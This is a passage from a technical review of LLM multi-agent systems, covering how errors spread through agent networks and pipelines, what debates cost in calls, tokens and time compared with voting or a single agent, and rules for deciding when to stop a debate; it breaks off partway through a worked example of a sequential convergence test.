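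Extra links give an error more routes to spread, but they also let each agent compare more answers. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, combine the two effects in one model, where agents can also reject a claim before repeating it and remember a correction for a while. The model's long-run condition assumes that every agent can eventually reach every other, so it doesn't apply to a one-way chain.

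In the paper's example, 32 agents each have an independent 65% chance of being right. Each agent takes a majority vote over its own answer and its neighbours' answers, and it needs 16 neighbours to be right 90% of the time. Suppose an agent holding a false claim exposes each neighbour to it 0.12 times on average before dropping it, and a third of exposed agents adopt it. With k neighbours, each holder then produces 0.04k new holders. That number is 0.64 at 16 neighbours and reaches 1 at 25, so teams with 16 to 24 neighbours per agent are accurate enough without letting a small error grow. If two-thirds of exposed agents adopt the claim, even 16 neighbours are too many, and no topology meets both requirements.

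The result changes if each sender has a fixed amount of communication to divide among its readers. Each new link then weakens the others, so each agent holding the error passes it to the same number of new agents on average, regardless of the number of links. A designer therefore needs to know whether an added reader gets a full extra message or a share of that fixed amount.

The threshold is also less sharp in a finite team. In simulations where a third of exposed agents adopted the claim, it reached at least seven of the 32 agents in 4.6% of runs with 16 neighbours, which is below the model's threshold. With 30 neighbours, which is above the threshold, it reached that many in only 19.6% of runs.

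Niu and colleagues then tested six copies of the model grok-4.3 on 36 invented yes-or-no tasks, with one agent starting with an error. On average, 0.667 of its direct readers adopted the error when it had two, 1.333 when it had four and 1.667 when it had five, a third each time. On the 12 tasks that continued further, 20% of the other agents adopted the error in the sparsest team and 33% in both denser ones. Adding links increased the number of direct readers who adopted the error, but going from four links per agent to five didn't raise the final share.

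### Adding up the routes through a workflow

A designer usually wants to know how much an error will change the final answer of a particular workflow that ends after a few steps. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) use a method called REPA to predict this from measurements of the individual agents. They run each question twice, once normally and once with an error inserted, and another language model scores how much each agent's input and output differ between the runs. From these scores, they estimate how strongly earlier messages affect each agent's input and how strongly a change in that input affects its output.

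Suppose the first agent passes on half of an inserted change. A second agent reads the result and passes on 80% of it. A third agent reads both, with each contributing half to its input, and passes on 90% of the combined change. The error has two routes to the final answer:

- **Agent 1 to agent 3:** 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.225
- **Agent 1 to agent 2 to agent 3:** 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.18

The predicted change in the final answer is 0.405 times the original one. REPA does the same with matrices, because it scores four kinds of error (factual errors, invented content, unfaithfulness to the source and irrelevance), and one kind can lead to another. The full formula is

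final change = C × (I + W + W² + … + Wᴸ) × M × B × z.

Here z is the inserted change, B describes how it enters the agents' inputs, and M describes how each agent turns a changed input into a changed output. W carries a change across one link and through the receiving agent, I is the identity matrix, L is the number of links on the longest route, and C selects the final answer.

No route is longer than L, so the sum ends there and the method works for a one-way chain. It also works for a debate if each model call is a separate point in the graph. The same agent is then a different point in each round, and all links run forward in time. Any finite exchange drawn this way has a spectral radius of 0, so the radius can't predict the outcome.

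Yu and colleagues tested REPA on three Qwen models with between 9 and 122 billion parameters and six workflows: a sequence, a parallel vote, a debate, a hierarchy, a feedback loop with a fixed number of rounds, and a mesh. The main questions came from HotpotQA and require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The comparison method, direct regression, estimates the final change from the inserted change without using the intermediate steps. The table shows the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if a method ranks all the test conditions in the right order, and the average size of the prediction error.

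| Model | REPA: correlation | Direct: correlation | REPA: error | Direct: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

REPA's average correlation was 0.84, against 0.47 for direct regression, which is good evidence that the intermediate steps help to predict which setups are most vulnerable. REPA was only slightly better than direct regression at predicting how large the change would be. The model that scored the differences was given a description of the inserted error, which may have influenced the scores despite instructions not to treat it as evidence.

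The paper also introduces ErrPropBench-10, a benchmark of 1,500 questions from seven subjects and three sets of multi-step questions. REPA's correlation across these ten areas averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. Its prediction error varied much more, from 0.02 to 0.49. On photosynthesis, for example, REPA ranked the conditions well, with a correlation of 0.82, but missed the actual changes by 0.39 on average.

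In the HotpotQA tests, an error in the input that the agents shared lowered final accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, while an error given directly to only one agent lowered it by about 2 to 4 points. When the error was in the shared input, the agents that might have corrected it had read it too. With Qwen2.5-14B, an error in the shared input reduced the mesh's accuracy from 38% to 8% but the feedback workflow's only from 34% to 28%.

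### Errors handed down a pipeline

In a pipeline, each agent does a different part of the job, starting from the previous agent's output. An engineer agent that receives a design based on the wrong data file may write correct code for the wrong file. A reviewer that checks only whether the code matches the design will then approve it. According to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), agents typically accept flawed input that a human colleague might question, so each agent builds on the last one's mistake.

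Agents do correct many factual errors if their task is to revise the whole answer. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had chains of two or three models write about ten topics, from DNA to the Roman Empire. Each model read the question and all earlier answers before writing its own. The researchers split the answers into single claims and scored each from 0 to 1, with higher scores for weaker support from the evidence. Over three agents, this hallucination score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

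They then traced what happened to individual claims between one agent and the next:

| What happened to the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| The next agent corrected it | 35.2% |
| The error stayed as it was | 21.3% |
| The error became weaker | 19.4% |
| The next agent deleted the claim | 11.4% |
| The error became worse | 7.3% |
| The next agent distorted or removed a true claim | 3.8% |
| The meaning changed in another way | 1.6% |

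About half of the false claims thus survived a handover in some form, far fewer than one would expect from the low recovery rates for codewords. The loss of true content helps explain why accuracy fell even as the hallucination score improved.

The main averages don't separate the effect of an agent's position from that of the model it ran. They are consistent only with GPT-5.3 always writing first and LLaMA-3-70B always writing third, so part of the improvement may come from the choice of the last model. In a separate test of all six orders, final scores ranged from 0.263 to 0.338 (lower is better), with the lowest in chains that ended with LLaMA. But GPT-5.3 also scored better when it wrote last (0.326 and 0.338) than when it wrote first (about 0.418), so reading earlier answers seems to have helped, though by less than the main result suggests.

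### Errors repeated among peers

Agents in a debate all work on the same question, so each can compare a false claim with its own answer, which should make errors easier to catch than in a pipeline. However, a claim can also return to the agent that first made it, now with other agents' support. The adoption formula treats each copy of a claim as a separate chance to persuade the agent reading it. This may describe how agents behave, even though the copies add no evidence.

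A discussion can also get worse without anyone introducing a clear falsehood. Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025), in *Stay Focused*, call this problem drift and measure it by scoring the team's answer after each round. The change in one round is

focus(r) = score after round r − score after round r − 1,

and a discussion has drifted if these changes add up to a negative number. Three agents running Llama-3.1-70B, each with a different expert role, discussed questions from ten datasets for seven rounds. The table compares the final answers with those after round 1 on five of the datasets. It also shows how many discussions drifted at any point and how many of those recovered.

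| Task | Better at the end | Worse at the end | Drifted at some point | Recovered, of those that drifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (WMT19) | 13.2% | 69.9% | 76.3% | 8.5% |
| Summaries (XSum) | 37.9% | 54.1% | 74.6% | 19.0% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 6.1% | 11.8% | 20.8% | 44.7% |
| Maths word problems (AQUA-RAT) | 3.8% | 4.7% | 8.4% | 39.1% |
| Multi-step questions (StrategyQA) | 3.7% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 18.5% |

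More discussions got worse than got better on all ten datasets. The figures for translation and summaries are high partly because even a small change in wording counts as a loss if it moves the text away from the reference answer. Drift was rarer on questions with fixed answers, but there it usually meant that the team had replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

In 99% of cases, the agents first agreed within the first two of seven rounds. Eight people examined 170 excerpts from discussions that had drifted. They most often found a lack of progress (60 excerpts), poor feedback (45) or a lack of clarity (43). Agents that had run out of substantial points repeated each other's arguments and proposed small changes, some of which made the answer worse. In 29 excerpts, the eight people found none of the listed problems, so a lower score doesn't always mean that the agents had visibly lost track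 of the question.

*Know the Shape, Find the Fault* reports a similar contrast between pipelines and shared conversations in records of 851 software-framework runs. Layered teams more often withheld information or ignored what earlier agents had sent, while teams with a shared message pool more often strayed from the instructions or contradicted themselves. In one such run, a reviewer asked for a file-transfer tool to handle interrupted transfers. The tester instead wrote tests for an unrelated function that squares numbers, and they passed the next review. Some of the contrast could come from the software, because different frameworks use different topologies, but the paper reports the same general pattern in runs that all used one framework.

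### When another turn corrects an error

Another turn is most likely to help if the agent writing it has a sound basis for rejecting the mistake. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, one agent's error did limited damage because the other agents still had the correct input. If all the agents have read the same false document, another round gives them nothing better to compare it with.

*Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers* (Meng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of individual messages by running the receiving agent with and without each one. With the small model Qwen3-4B, 5.7% of messages corrected a wrong answer, 1.2% turned a right answer into a wrong one, and the rest did not change whether the answer was right.

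The messages raised Qwen3-4B's average accuracy but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, another small model. In another test by Meng and colleagues, extra messages could raise or lower Gemma's accuracy, depending on whether they supported the right answer or a wrong one.

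## What interaction costs in calls, tokens and time

A team that makes more model calls usually answers more questions correctly, even if its agents never communicate, so comparing a nine-call debate with a single answer can't show whether the discussion helped. In tests on small models, *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) found that three agents debating for three rounds beat one agent by 3.3 percentage points on GSM8K and 6.6 on MMLU. The debate had no lead on either test over a vote among nine independent answers, and it scored 2.3 points lower than the vote on common-sense questions.

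A fair test gives each protocol the same budget, but a budget can limit calls, tokens, money or time. *PACE* (2026) points out that two systems using the same number of tokens can still differ in price and delay.

### Calls, price and delay

In the earlier example of a debate with full history, the question has 100 tokens, every answer has 200, and the program adds the question to each agent's record again in every round. We assume that each call takes ten seconds and that an output token costs four times as much as an input token, the ratio *Beyond Frameworks* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used for GPT-4o.

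| Protocol | Calls | Tokens read | Tokens written | Price, in input tokens | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of three | 3 | 300 | 600 | 2,700 | 10 s |
| Vote of fifteen | 15 | 1,500 | 3,000 | 13,500 | 10 s |
| Three agents debating for five rounds | 15 | 22,500 | 3,000 | 34,500 | 50 s |

The debate makes the same number of calls as the vote of fifteen, but it uses 5.7 times as many tokens, costs 2.6 times as much and takes five times as long.

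Agents in the same round can write at the same time, so adding agents uses more tokens but causes little delay. Adding a round uses more tokens and also causes delay, because no agent can start until the slowest one in the previous round has finished. The total waiting time is the sum of the slowest call in each round. If one call in ten takes 30 seconds instead of 10, a round of three agents lasts 15.4 seconds on average and five rounds last 77. With the same delays, the vote of fifteen averages 26 seconds because it usually includes at least one slow call.

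Running calls in parallel also requires enough hardware. In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, Jiawei Xu and colleagues (2026) timed Qwen-3 8B on programming problems. A single answer took 2.6 seconds on average, but a vote among five answers took 17.4 seconds, longer than the 13 seconds that five single answers would take in a row. The calls were probably competing for the same processors.

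A protocol that uses fewer tokens can take longer. Wang and colleagues had five GPT-4o agents predict where a hospital patient would go after discharge, with each agent seeing a different part of the patient's record. When all five wrote at once, they took 3.28 rounds to finish and read 25,663 tokens. When they spoke in a fixed order and read what others had just said, they took 1.30 rounds, read 6,470 tokens and were more accurate (57.8% against 50.7%). But the fixed order probably took longer, because 1.30 rounds of five agents speaking in turn is about 6.5 messages in a row, compared with 3.28 steps when all five wrote at once.

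### Votes and debates with equal budgets

Debating agents use most of their extra tokens for reading. In the tests by Bertalanič and Fortuna, they used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as agents that corrected their own work alone, although both groups wrote about the same amount.

*Think More or Read More?* (2026) treats reading and reasoning as competing uses of one token budget. Suppose an agent can use 2,000 tokens per call and has to read four answers of 300 tokens each. That leaves 800 tokens for reasoning, while an agent in a vote can use nearly all 2,000. With a budget of 20,000 tokens, the same reading would take up only 6%. In the paper's experiments, voting did at least as well as debate in 93% of 980 equal-budget comparisons, and debate was significantly better in only 0.5%. As the example suggests, the gap was largest under tight budgets and nearly vanished under a loose one.

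*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate beat voting only slightly on average, because losses on some questions cancelled out many of its wins on others.

### Ten calls on product descriptions

One comparison with equal numbers of calls seems to favour debate. In *MADIAVE*, Huang and Caragea (2025) asked agents to infer unstated features of products, such as the neckline of a dress, from a photo and a title. On 1,610 products, they report 87.9% accuracy for two GPT-4o agents debating for five rounds, 86.7% for a vote over ten independent answers, and 85.7% for a single answer.

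However, the 87.9% doesn't come from one debate. It matches an average that takes the two agents' best result in each product category: five rounds for clothing, three for household goods and two for the other three categories. Choosing the number of rounds after seeing the results gives debate an advantage that the vote didn't have. The paper's separate comparison of team sizes and rounds gives 86.8% for the five-round debate, almost the same as the vote. (The debate's category scores, weighted by the number of products, would give 87.2%.)

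| Protocol | Calls | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Vote of ten | 10 | 86.7 |
| 2 agents, 5 rounds | 10 | 86.8 |
| 5 agents, 2 rounds | 10 | 86.2 |
| 4 agents, 2 rounds | 8 | 85.2 |
| 3 agents, 2 rounds | 6 | 86.8 |
| 2 agents, 3 rounds | 6 | 87.4 |
| 2 agents, 2 rounds | 4 | 87.4 |

Huang and Caragea describe this as a fixed budget of ten calls, but only two of the debates use all ten. Of those two, the one with fewer agents and more rounds did slightly better. The best result used four calls, with two agents revising their answers once. The standard error of each score is about 0.8 points, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but there is no evidence in these results that the other six calls help. Whether debate beats voting at four calls is also unknown, because the study didn't test a four-call vote.

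*Beyond Symmetric Agents* also found that nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. Accuracy in its mixed teams rose from 84.6% after one round to 87.2% after two and then stayed flat through the fifth.

That one exchange still more than doubled GPT-4o's average time in the product tests, from 3.7 to 8.0 seconds. Weaker models gained more for each added second. Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, gained 1.3 percentage points per second, compared with 0.12 for OpenAI's o1. GPT-4o's reported token count rose by only 24%, from 80 to 100, but counts that small probably cover only one answer and exclude the text the agents read.

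### One agent with the whole budget

A designer could also give the entire budget to one agent and let it reason for longer. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares this with several kinds of team on questions that require combining several facts. Every system had the same limit on thinking tokens, which are the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers, so the limit doesn't count the text that agents read from one another. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers for four models on two benchmarks.

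| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Agents working in sequence | Debate | Independent answers, then a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

At limits of 500 tokens or more, the single agent had the highest average score. Debate came close at the higher limits, but only by using more of the tokens it was allowed. With Qwen3-30B and a limit of 10,000 tokens on FRAMES, one of the two benchmarks, the single agent used 1,307 thinking tokens on average and scored 26.3%, the debate used 4,061 and scored 24.0%, and the independent agents used 5,571 and scored 26.3%.

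The teams' lead at 100 tokens is partly due to their using more tokens than the limit. The limit is only approximate for Google's Gemini models, and each separate call can exceed it. On the other benchmark, MuSiQue, the sequential team running Gemini 2.5 Pro used 320 thinking tokens under the 100-token limit, while the single agent used 84.

There were exceptions at higher limits too. Debate with Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the single agent on MuSiQue at every limit, for example by 47.0% to 41.9% at 5,000 tokens. The agents in these debates shared only their final answers. Du and colleagues had found that debate is less accurate when agents don't share their reasoning, so these tests may underestimate what a fuller exchange could achieve with the same thinking budget.

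Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's advantage with a result from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can read, and M the messages that a team produces from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. An ideal agent with C could always write the team's messages itself and then answer as the team would, so it can't do worse. The inequality doesn't apply to a team with distributed information if no single agent can read all of C. It also compares ideal readers, while a real model can lose track of facts in a long text.

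To test that weakness, they damaged the agents' reasoning before the final answer, using Qwen3-30B and a limit of 1,000 tokens. The single agent did better when they randomly masked or replaced 30% of the words or tokens, but the sequential team did better at 70%. Adding irrelevant sentences did not put the team ahead. A team may therefore help when an agent's own reasoning has become unreliable, though random damage only roughly imitates how models go wrong.

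### One agent playing every role

If all agents run the same model, one agent can carry out the team's whole procedure by playing each role in turn. Jiawei Xu and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini on six benchmarks covering programming, maths and reading. With procedures designed by the program AFlow, separate agents averaged 78.9 and a single agent averaged 77.7. With procedures designed by the researchers' own program, OneFlow, both averaged about 79.

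A single conversation can cost less than separate agents because the model can store its calculations for text it has already read and process only the new text at each step. Separate agents process shared text again. The researchers estimated that a single conversation cut the total cost from $6.28 to $4.09 for AFlow's procedures and from $2.14 to $1.71 for OneFlow's, assuming that every possible calculation is reused. When they ran Qwen-3 8B on their own hardware, the time changed little, falling from 55.0 to 53.5 seconds for AFlow and rising from 4.3 to 4.8 seconds for OneFlow.

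A single conversation can't produce the independent answers that a vote needs, because each role reads what the earlier roles wrote. A single model also can't replace a team of different models.

### Teams that act through tools

Teams have more to gain when the work itself can be divided. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, studied tasks in which agents search, run programs or change files and then respond to the results. The latest version covers 260 combinations of model, task and team design, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It compares a single agent with four kinds of team:

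- **Independent:** three agents work alone, and a final step joins their outputs without checking them against each other.
- **Decentralized:** three agents debate for three rounds.
- **Centralized:** a coordinator assigns work to three agents and combines their results.
- **Hybrid:** the agents have a coordinator and can also message one another.

| | One agent | Independent | Decentralized | Centralized | Hybrid |
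|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns per task | 7.2 | 11.4 | 26.1 | 27.7 | 44.3 |
| Coordination overhead | 0% | 58% | 263% | 285% | 515% |
| Average success | 46.6% | 37.0% | 47.7% | 46.3% | 45.2% |
| Error amplification | 1.0 | 17.2 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.1 |

A turn here is one step of reasoning and response, so an agent can take several before it sends a message. The overhead is the percentage of extra turns compared with a single agent. The decentralized team takes 26.1 turns and a single agent takes 7.2, so the team's overhead is 263%. This figure doesn't measure tokens, and it doesn't measure waiting time because several agents can work at the same time.

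Kim and colleagues say they gave all systems equal reasoning budgets, averaging 4,800 tokens per attempt, but other details suggest that the teams had larger budgets. The settings allow a single agent ten steps, while three debating agents get three steps each in each of three rounds, or 27 in total. They also report that success per 1,000 tokens was 2.8 times as high for the single agent as for the decentralized team, even though their success rates were nearly equal, which implies that the team used almost three times as many tokens. The equal budgets probably cover only part of the text, so the results where teams did worse than the single agent are more convincing than those where they did better.

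The amplification figures are estimates, based on tokens in the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures create. A value of 17.2 does not mean 17 times as many failures, which would be impossible because the single agent already failed on 53% of attempts. The paper also divides the team's failure rate by the single agent's and reports a ratio of about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates in the table give failure ratios of 1.18 for independent agents, 1.01 for the centralized team and 0.98 for the decentralized one.

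### Which tasks gained from a team

The averages hide large differences between tasks. The next table gives success rates in percent.

| Task | One agent | Independent | Decentralized | Centralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 35 | 55 | 61 | 63 |
| Office tasks (WorkBench) | 63 | 56 | 66 | 62 |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 32 | 21 | 35 | 32 |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52 | 44 | 49 | 51 |
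| Crafting in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 57 | 17 | 33 | 28 |

On Terminal-Bench, a sixth benchmark made up of command-line tasks, the single agent scored 34%, independent agents 35% and the centralized team 28%. Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified used only 20 tasks each, so small differences on them mean little.

Financial analysis suits a team because the parts of a question are largely separate. One agent can read the news about a merger while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. In the crafting tasks, however, each step depends on the one before. A single agent made a stone wall in three steps, looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the item. In a centralized team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked an inventory that everyone could already see, and only the third did the crafting.

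Much of the gain on financial tasks didn't require communication. Independent agents raised the success rate by 20 percentage points, and the centralized team added another eight, so the extra steps and wider search may explain more of the improvement than the exchange of messages. On web research, independent agents did much worse than a single agent, while debating agents outperformed it.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to help less once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. This was their most robust statistical result, although debate still helped slightly on the office tasks, where the single agent scored 63%. Teams also helped two newer models on web research, where the best team raised Gemini 3.0 Pro from 36% to 50% and GPT-5.2 from 45% to 48%. The study's formula for choosing a team design predicted that the hybrid would be best for all three new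 models in this test, but the hybrid was not the best design for any of them.

### The price of adapting

A dynamic protocol uses extra compute to make its decisions. A program can compare answers with very little compute, but a manager, judge or router that runs a language model makes extra calls and has to read the discussion first. These calls also tend to add delay, since the other agents wait for the decision.

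Suppose three agents debate for five rounds, responding in parallel, and a manager reviews each round after they finish. If every call takes ten seconds, adding the manager raises the number of calls from 15 to 20 but doubles the total time from 50 to 100 seconds. If the manager ends the debate after three rounds, the team makes only 12 calls but still takes 60 seconds, longer than the full debate without a manager.

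The resources adaptation requires depend heavily on who makes the decisions. In one version of the hospital task, Wang and colleagues had an instructor choose the speakers, summarise the discussion and decide when to finish. In another, the agents themselves chose whether to speak and whom to address.

| Protocol | Accuracy | Tokens read | Tokens written | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with the whole record | 57.8 | 1,281 | 129 | 1.00 |
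| Fixed speaking order | 57.8 | 6,470 | 854 | 1.30 |
| Instructor, agents speak in order | 58.8 | 4,867 | 841 | 1.03 |
| Agents choose whom to address | 50.8 | 348,035 | 58,795 | 9.91 |

At GPT-4o's price ratio, letting the agents choose their own recipients cost about 70 times as much as using the instructor. Most of the extra cost came from longer discussions, but the agents also wrote their own summaries, so the freedom to choose recipients wasn't the only cause. The difference was smaller when the agents checked factual claims: those that chose their own recipients read 30,085 tokens and scored 86.4%, while an instructor-led team read 2,111 and scored 86.9%.

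The instructor-led team cost less than most other teams, but a single agent with all the information cost even less. On the hospital task, the single agent cost about a fifth as much as the instructor-led team and was nearly as accurate. On the factual claims, it read only 283 tokens and scored 90.5%.

Adapting a team before the run also takes calls, tokens and time. AFlow and OneFlow search for a good procedure over 20 rounds, using Claude Sonnet 4 to propose changes and testing each new version on sample questions. The costs that Jiawei Xu and colleagues report are for running the finished procedures and don't include this search. A designer who reuses a procedure on thousands of similar questions needs to search only once, but one who needs a new procedure for every question has to run a full search each time.

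## Deciding during the run whether to hold another round

A program with a stopping rule makes its first decision once the agents have answered independently, when it can still skip the discussion altogether. Whether it should do so depends on the question. By the earlier formula for how a revision changes accuracy, (1 − p)b − pa, another round helps only if

p < b/(a + b),

where p is now the chance that an agent's current answer is right, a the chance that it abandons a right answer and b the chance that it corrects a wrong one. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, another round helps when p is below 0.75. It adds 10 percentage points at p = 0.5 but takes away 8 at p = 0.95. A good stopping rule therefore has to tell likely right answers from likely wrong ones, using only what the program can observe, such as whether the agents agree and how confident they are. A rule can also save calls without improving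 any answers. In the belief model by Choi and colleagues, where the expected belief never changes, that is all it can do.

### Opening a debate only when two agents disagree

The signal that takes the least compute is whether two independent answers match. In *HCP-MAD*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026) built a system around this check, using Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-32B.

1. Both models answer the question alone. If the answers match, the system returns that answer.
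2. If they differ, the models read and criticise each other's reasoning and revise their answers. This debate ends when they agree or when it reaches a round limit. It also ends if they swap answers twice in a row, or if both stick to their conflicting answers for two rounds in a row.
3. If they still disagree, additional agents vote. Some answer the question from scratch, and others first read a summary of the debate.

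On MMLU, most questions never got past the first step:

| Step that produced the answer | Share of questions | Correct | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers match | 80.1% | 92.2% | 980 |
| Debate between the two models | 14.3% | 64.3% | 5,695 |
| Vote by additional agents | 5.6% | 62.2% | 6,736 |

The system used 1,977 tokens per question on average. When Liu and colleagues removed the early exit, so that the models also discussed questions on which they already agreed, it used 3,951 tokens and accuracy barely changed, from 86.30% to 86.36%. The rules for ending fruitless debates saved a further 776 tokens per question.

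The next table gives averages over six benchmarks. DOWN is an earlier method by Eo and colleagues that starts a debate only when confidence in the first answer is low.

| Method | Models | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | Qwen | 78.1 | 1,376 |
| Debate | Qwen | 79.0 | 6,111 |
| Debate | Llama | 77.7 | 7,413 |
| DOWN | Both | 80.1 | 2,638 |
| HCP-MAD | Both | 82.5 | 2,137 |

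The saving in tokens is better supported than the gain in accuracy, because the standard debates each used only one model. When Liu and colleagues ran HCP-MAD with agents that all used the same model, its accuracy on MMLU dropped to 82.8%, below the 83.9% of a standard debate among Qwen agents, but it still used only 2,158 tokens.

Allowing more rounds didn't seem to help deadlocked models. On GPQA, accuracy was 55.1% with a limit of two rounds, 54.0% with four and 50.0% with six. The test had only 198 questions, so the decline could be due to chance.

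The early exit lets some wrong answers through without discussion, which the averages don't show. On MMLU, about 8% of the matching first answers were wrong, or 6.3 of every 100 questions in all. The system got 13.7 of every 100 questions wrong in total, so nearly half its mistakes were on questions that the agents never discussed.

*SMADE-IE* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreement in a similar way when agents label names and relations in a text. If one agent labels "Apple" as an organisation and another as a product, the system holds a debate about that word alone. The debate ends when new arguments barely change the estimated support for each label, or when one label is very probably ahead. On the DocRED document set, the system used 3,240 tokens per sample, compared with 21,784 for an earlier multi-agent method. Much of this reduction came from calling fewer agents in the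 first place, and Huang and colleagues didn't test the stopping rule separately.

### Starting from one agent's confidence

A confidence check needs only one agent to answer at first. In Yoa and colleagues' LASE system, a leader agent answers alone, and the program checks the probabilities the model gave to the tokens in its final answer. The program counts the leader as uncertain if the least likely token falls below a set probability, or if probability was spread too evenly across possible tokens at any point. It then calls a second agent to challenge the answer, and the leader revises. If the leader is still uncertain, the program calls a supporting agent and, if necessary, an expert. The leader consults one agent at a time, so no agent has to read a whole team's answers.

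With Gemini 2.0 Flash on MATH-500, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 80.0 | 700 |
| Vote of seven | 86.4 | 5,200 |
| Three agents debating for two rounds | 74.8 | 11,800 |
| LASE | 87.2 | 1,100 |

LASE was about as accurate as the vote at about a fifth of the cost. The exact accuracies may not be reliable, though. A single GPT-4.1-mini agent scored 73.0% on MATH-500 but 79.8% on a set of only the hardest problems, which suggests that the way answers were marked affected the scores.

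Yoa and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much such a system gains over the leader alone:

gain in accuracy ≥ u × ρ × δ.

Here u is the share of questions on which the leader is uncertain, ρ is the chance that a consulted agent then gives a response pointing clearly to the right answer, and δ is how much such a response raises the leader's chance of being right. If u is 20%, ρ is 50%, and δ is 30 percentage points, the gain is at least 3 percentage points. The proof assumes that consultations that don't produce such a response do no harm on average. That is doubtful, given how often agents in the tests by Wynn and colleagues gave up correct answers.

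The confidence measure did separate good answers from bad ones. Across 2,000 answers to MATH-500 problems, 85.5% were right when the least likely token had a probability of at least 0.99, and 50.9% were right when it was below 0.5. But about one in seven of the most confident answers was wrong, and a confidence check would miss those.

*From Argument Components to Graphs* (Baba and Chudziak, 2026) measured how a system's performance changes as it debates more of its cases. The task was to decide whether one statement in a student essay supports another, attacks it or has no such relation to it. A first model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, estimated the probability of each label. If its top probability was too low, two agents argued for the two most likely labels and a judge running Gemini 2.5 Pro decided. The score in the table is macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives the rare "attack" label as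 much weight as the common ones.

| Share of the 2,407 cases debated | Score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.562 |
| 7% | 0.571 |
| 14% | 0.585 |
| 48% | 0.571 |
| 100% | 0.561 |

Debating only the least certain 14% of cases scored best, while debating every case was no better than skipping debate. The formula for p predicts this pattern, but the evidence is weak. Baba and Chudziak chose the 14% setting after seeing these scores, and the test set contains only 42 attacks. The judge was also a stronger model than the one that made the first estimate, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.578 on its own, so the debate itself may have added very little.

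*iMAD* (2025) replaces the fixed threshold with a trained classifier that looks for signs of hesitation in a single agent's response. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, it used 68% fewer tokens than debating every question and was the most accurate method tested. On MMLU, debating every question was slightly more accurate. Wrong answers to short factual questions often sounded fluent and confident, so the classifier missed some cases that needed discussion.

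### A sequential test for convergence

A program can add up evidence over several rounds of a debate before it decides to stop. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026) does this with the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Manufacturers use the test to check batches of goods, and medical researchers use it to decide when a trial has enough data.

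The procedure compares two hypotheses: the agents have converged, or they haven't. It works as follows.

1. Before using the system, the designer runs some debates with known outcomes and records the scores described in step 2. The designer fits one curve, f₀, to the scores of debates that haven't converged, and another, f₁, to the scores of those that have.
2. After each round, a judge model reads the agents' latest positions and gives a score s between 0 and 1 for how closely they agree.
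3. The program adds ln(f₁(s)/f₀(s)) to a running total. A score that is more typical of converged debates raises the total, and a score more typical of unconverged ones lowers it.
4. If the total reaches an upper threshold, the program stops and reports a consensus. If it falls to a lower threshold, the program stops and reports that there is none. Otherwise it holds another round, up to a limit of eight.

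With α for the tolerated chance of declaring a consensus that isn't there and β for the tolerated chance of missing a real one, the thresholds are

upper = ln((1 − β)/α) and lower = ln(β/(1 − α)).

If both chances are 5%, the thresholds are ln 19 and −ln 19, or about 2.94 and −2.94. The program therefore stops once the scores are 19 times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other.

For the curves, Morandi uses beta distributions, a flexible family for quantities between 0 and 1. In the main simulation, scores follow Beta(3.5, 6) before convergence, with an average of 0.37, and Beta(6, 3) after it, with an average of 0.67. These are planning values and don't come from real debates. With them, a score s adds

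2.5 ln s − 3 ln(1 − s) − 0.577

to the total. Suppose the judge gives 0.60 after the first round and 0.75 after the second:

| Round | Score | How much likelier after convergence | Added to the total | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 2.4 times | 0.89 | 0.89 |
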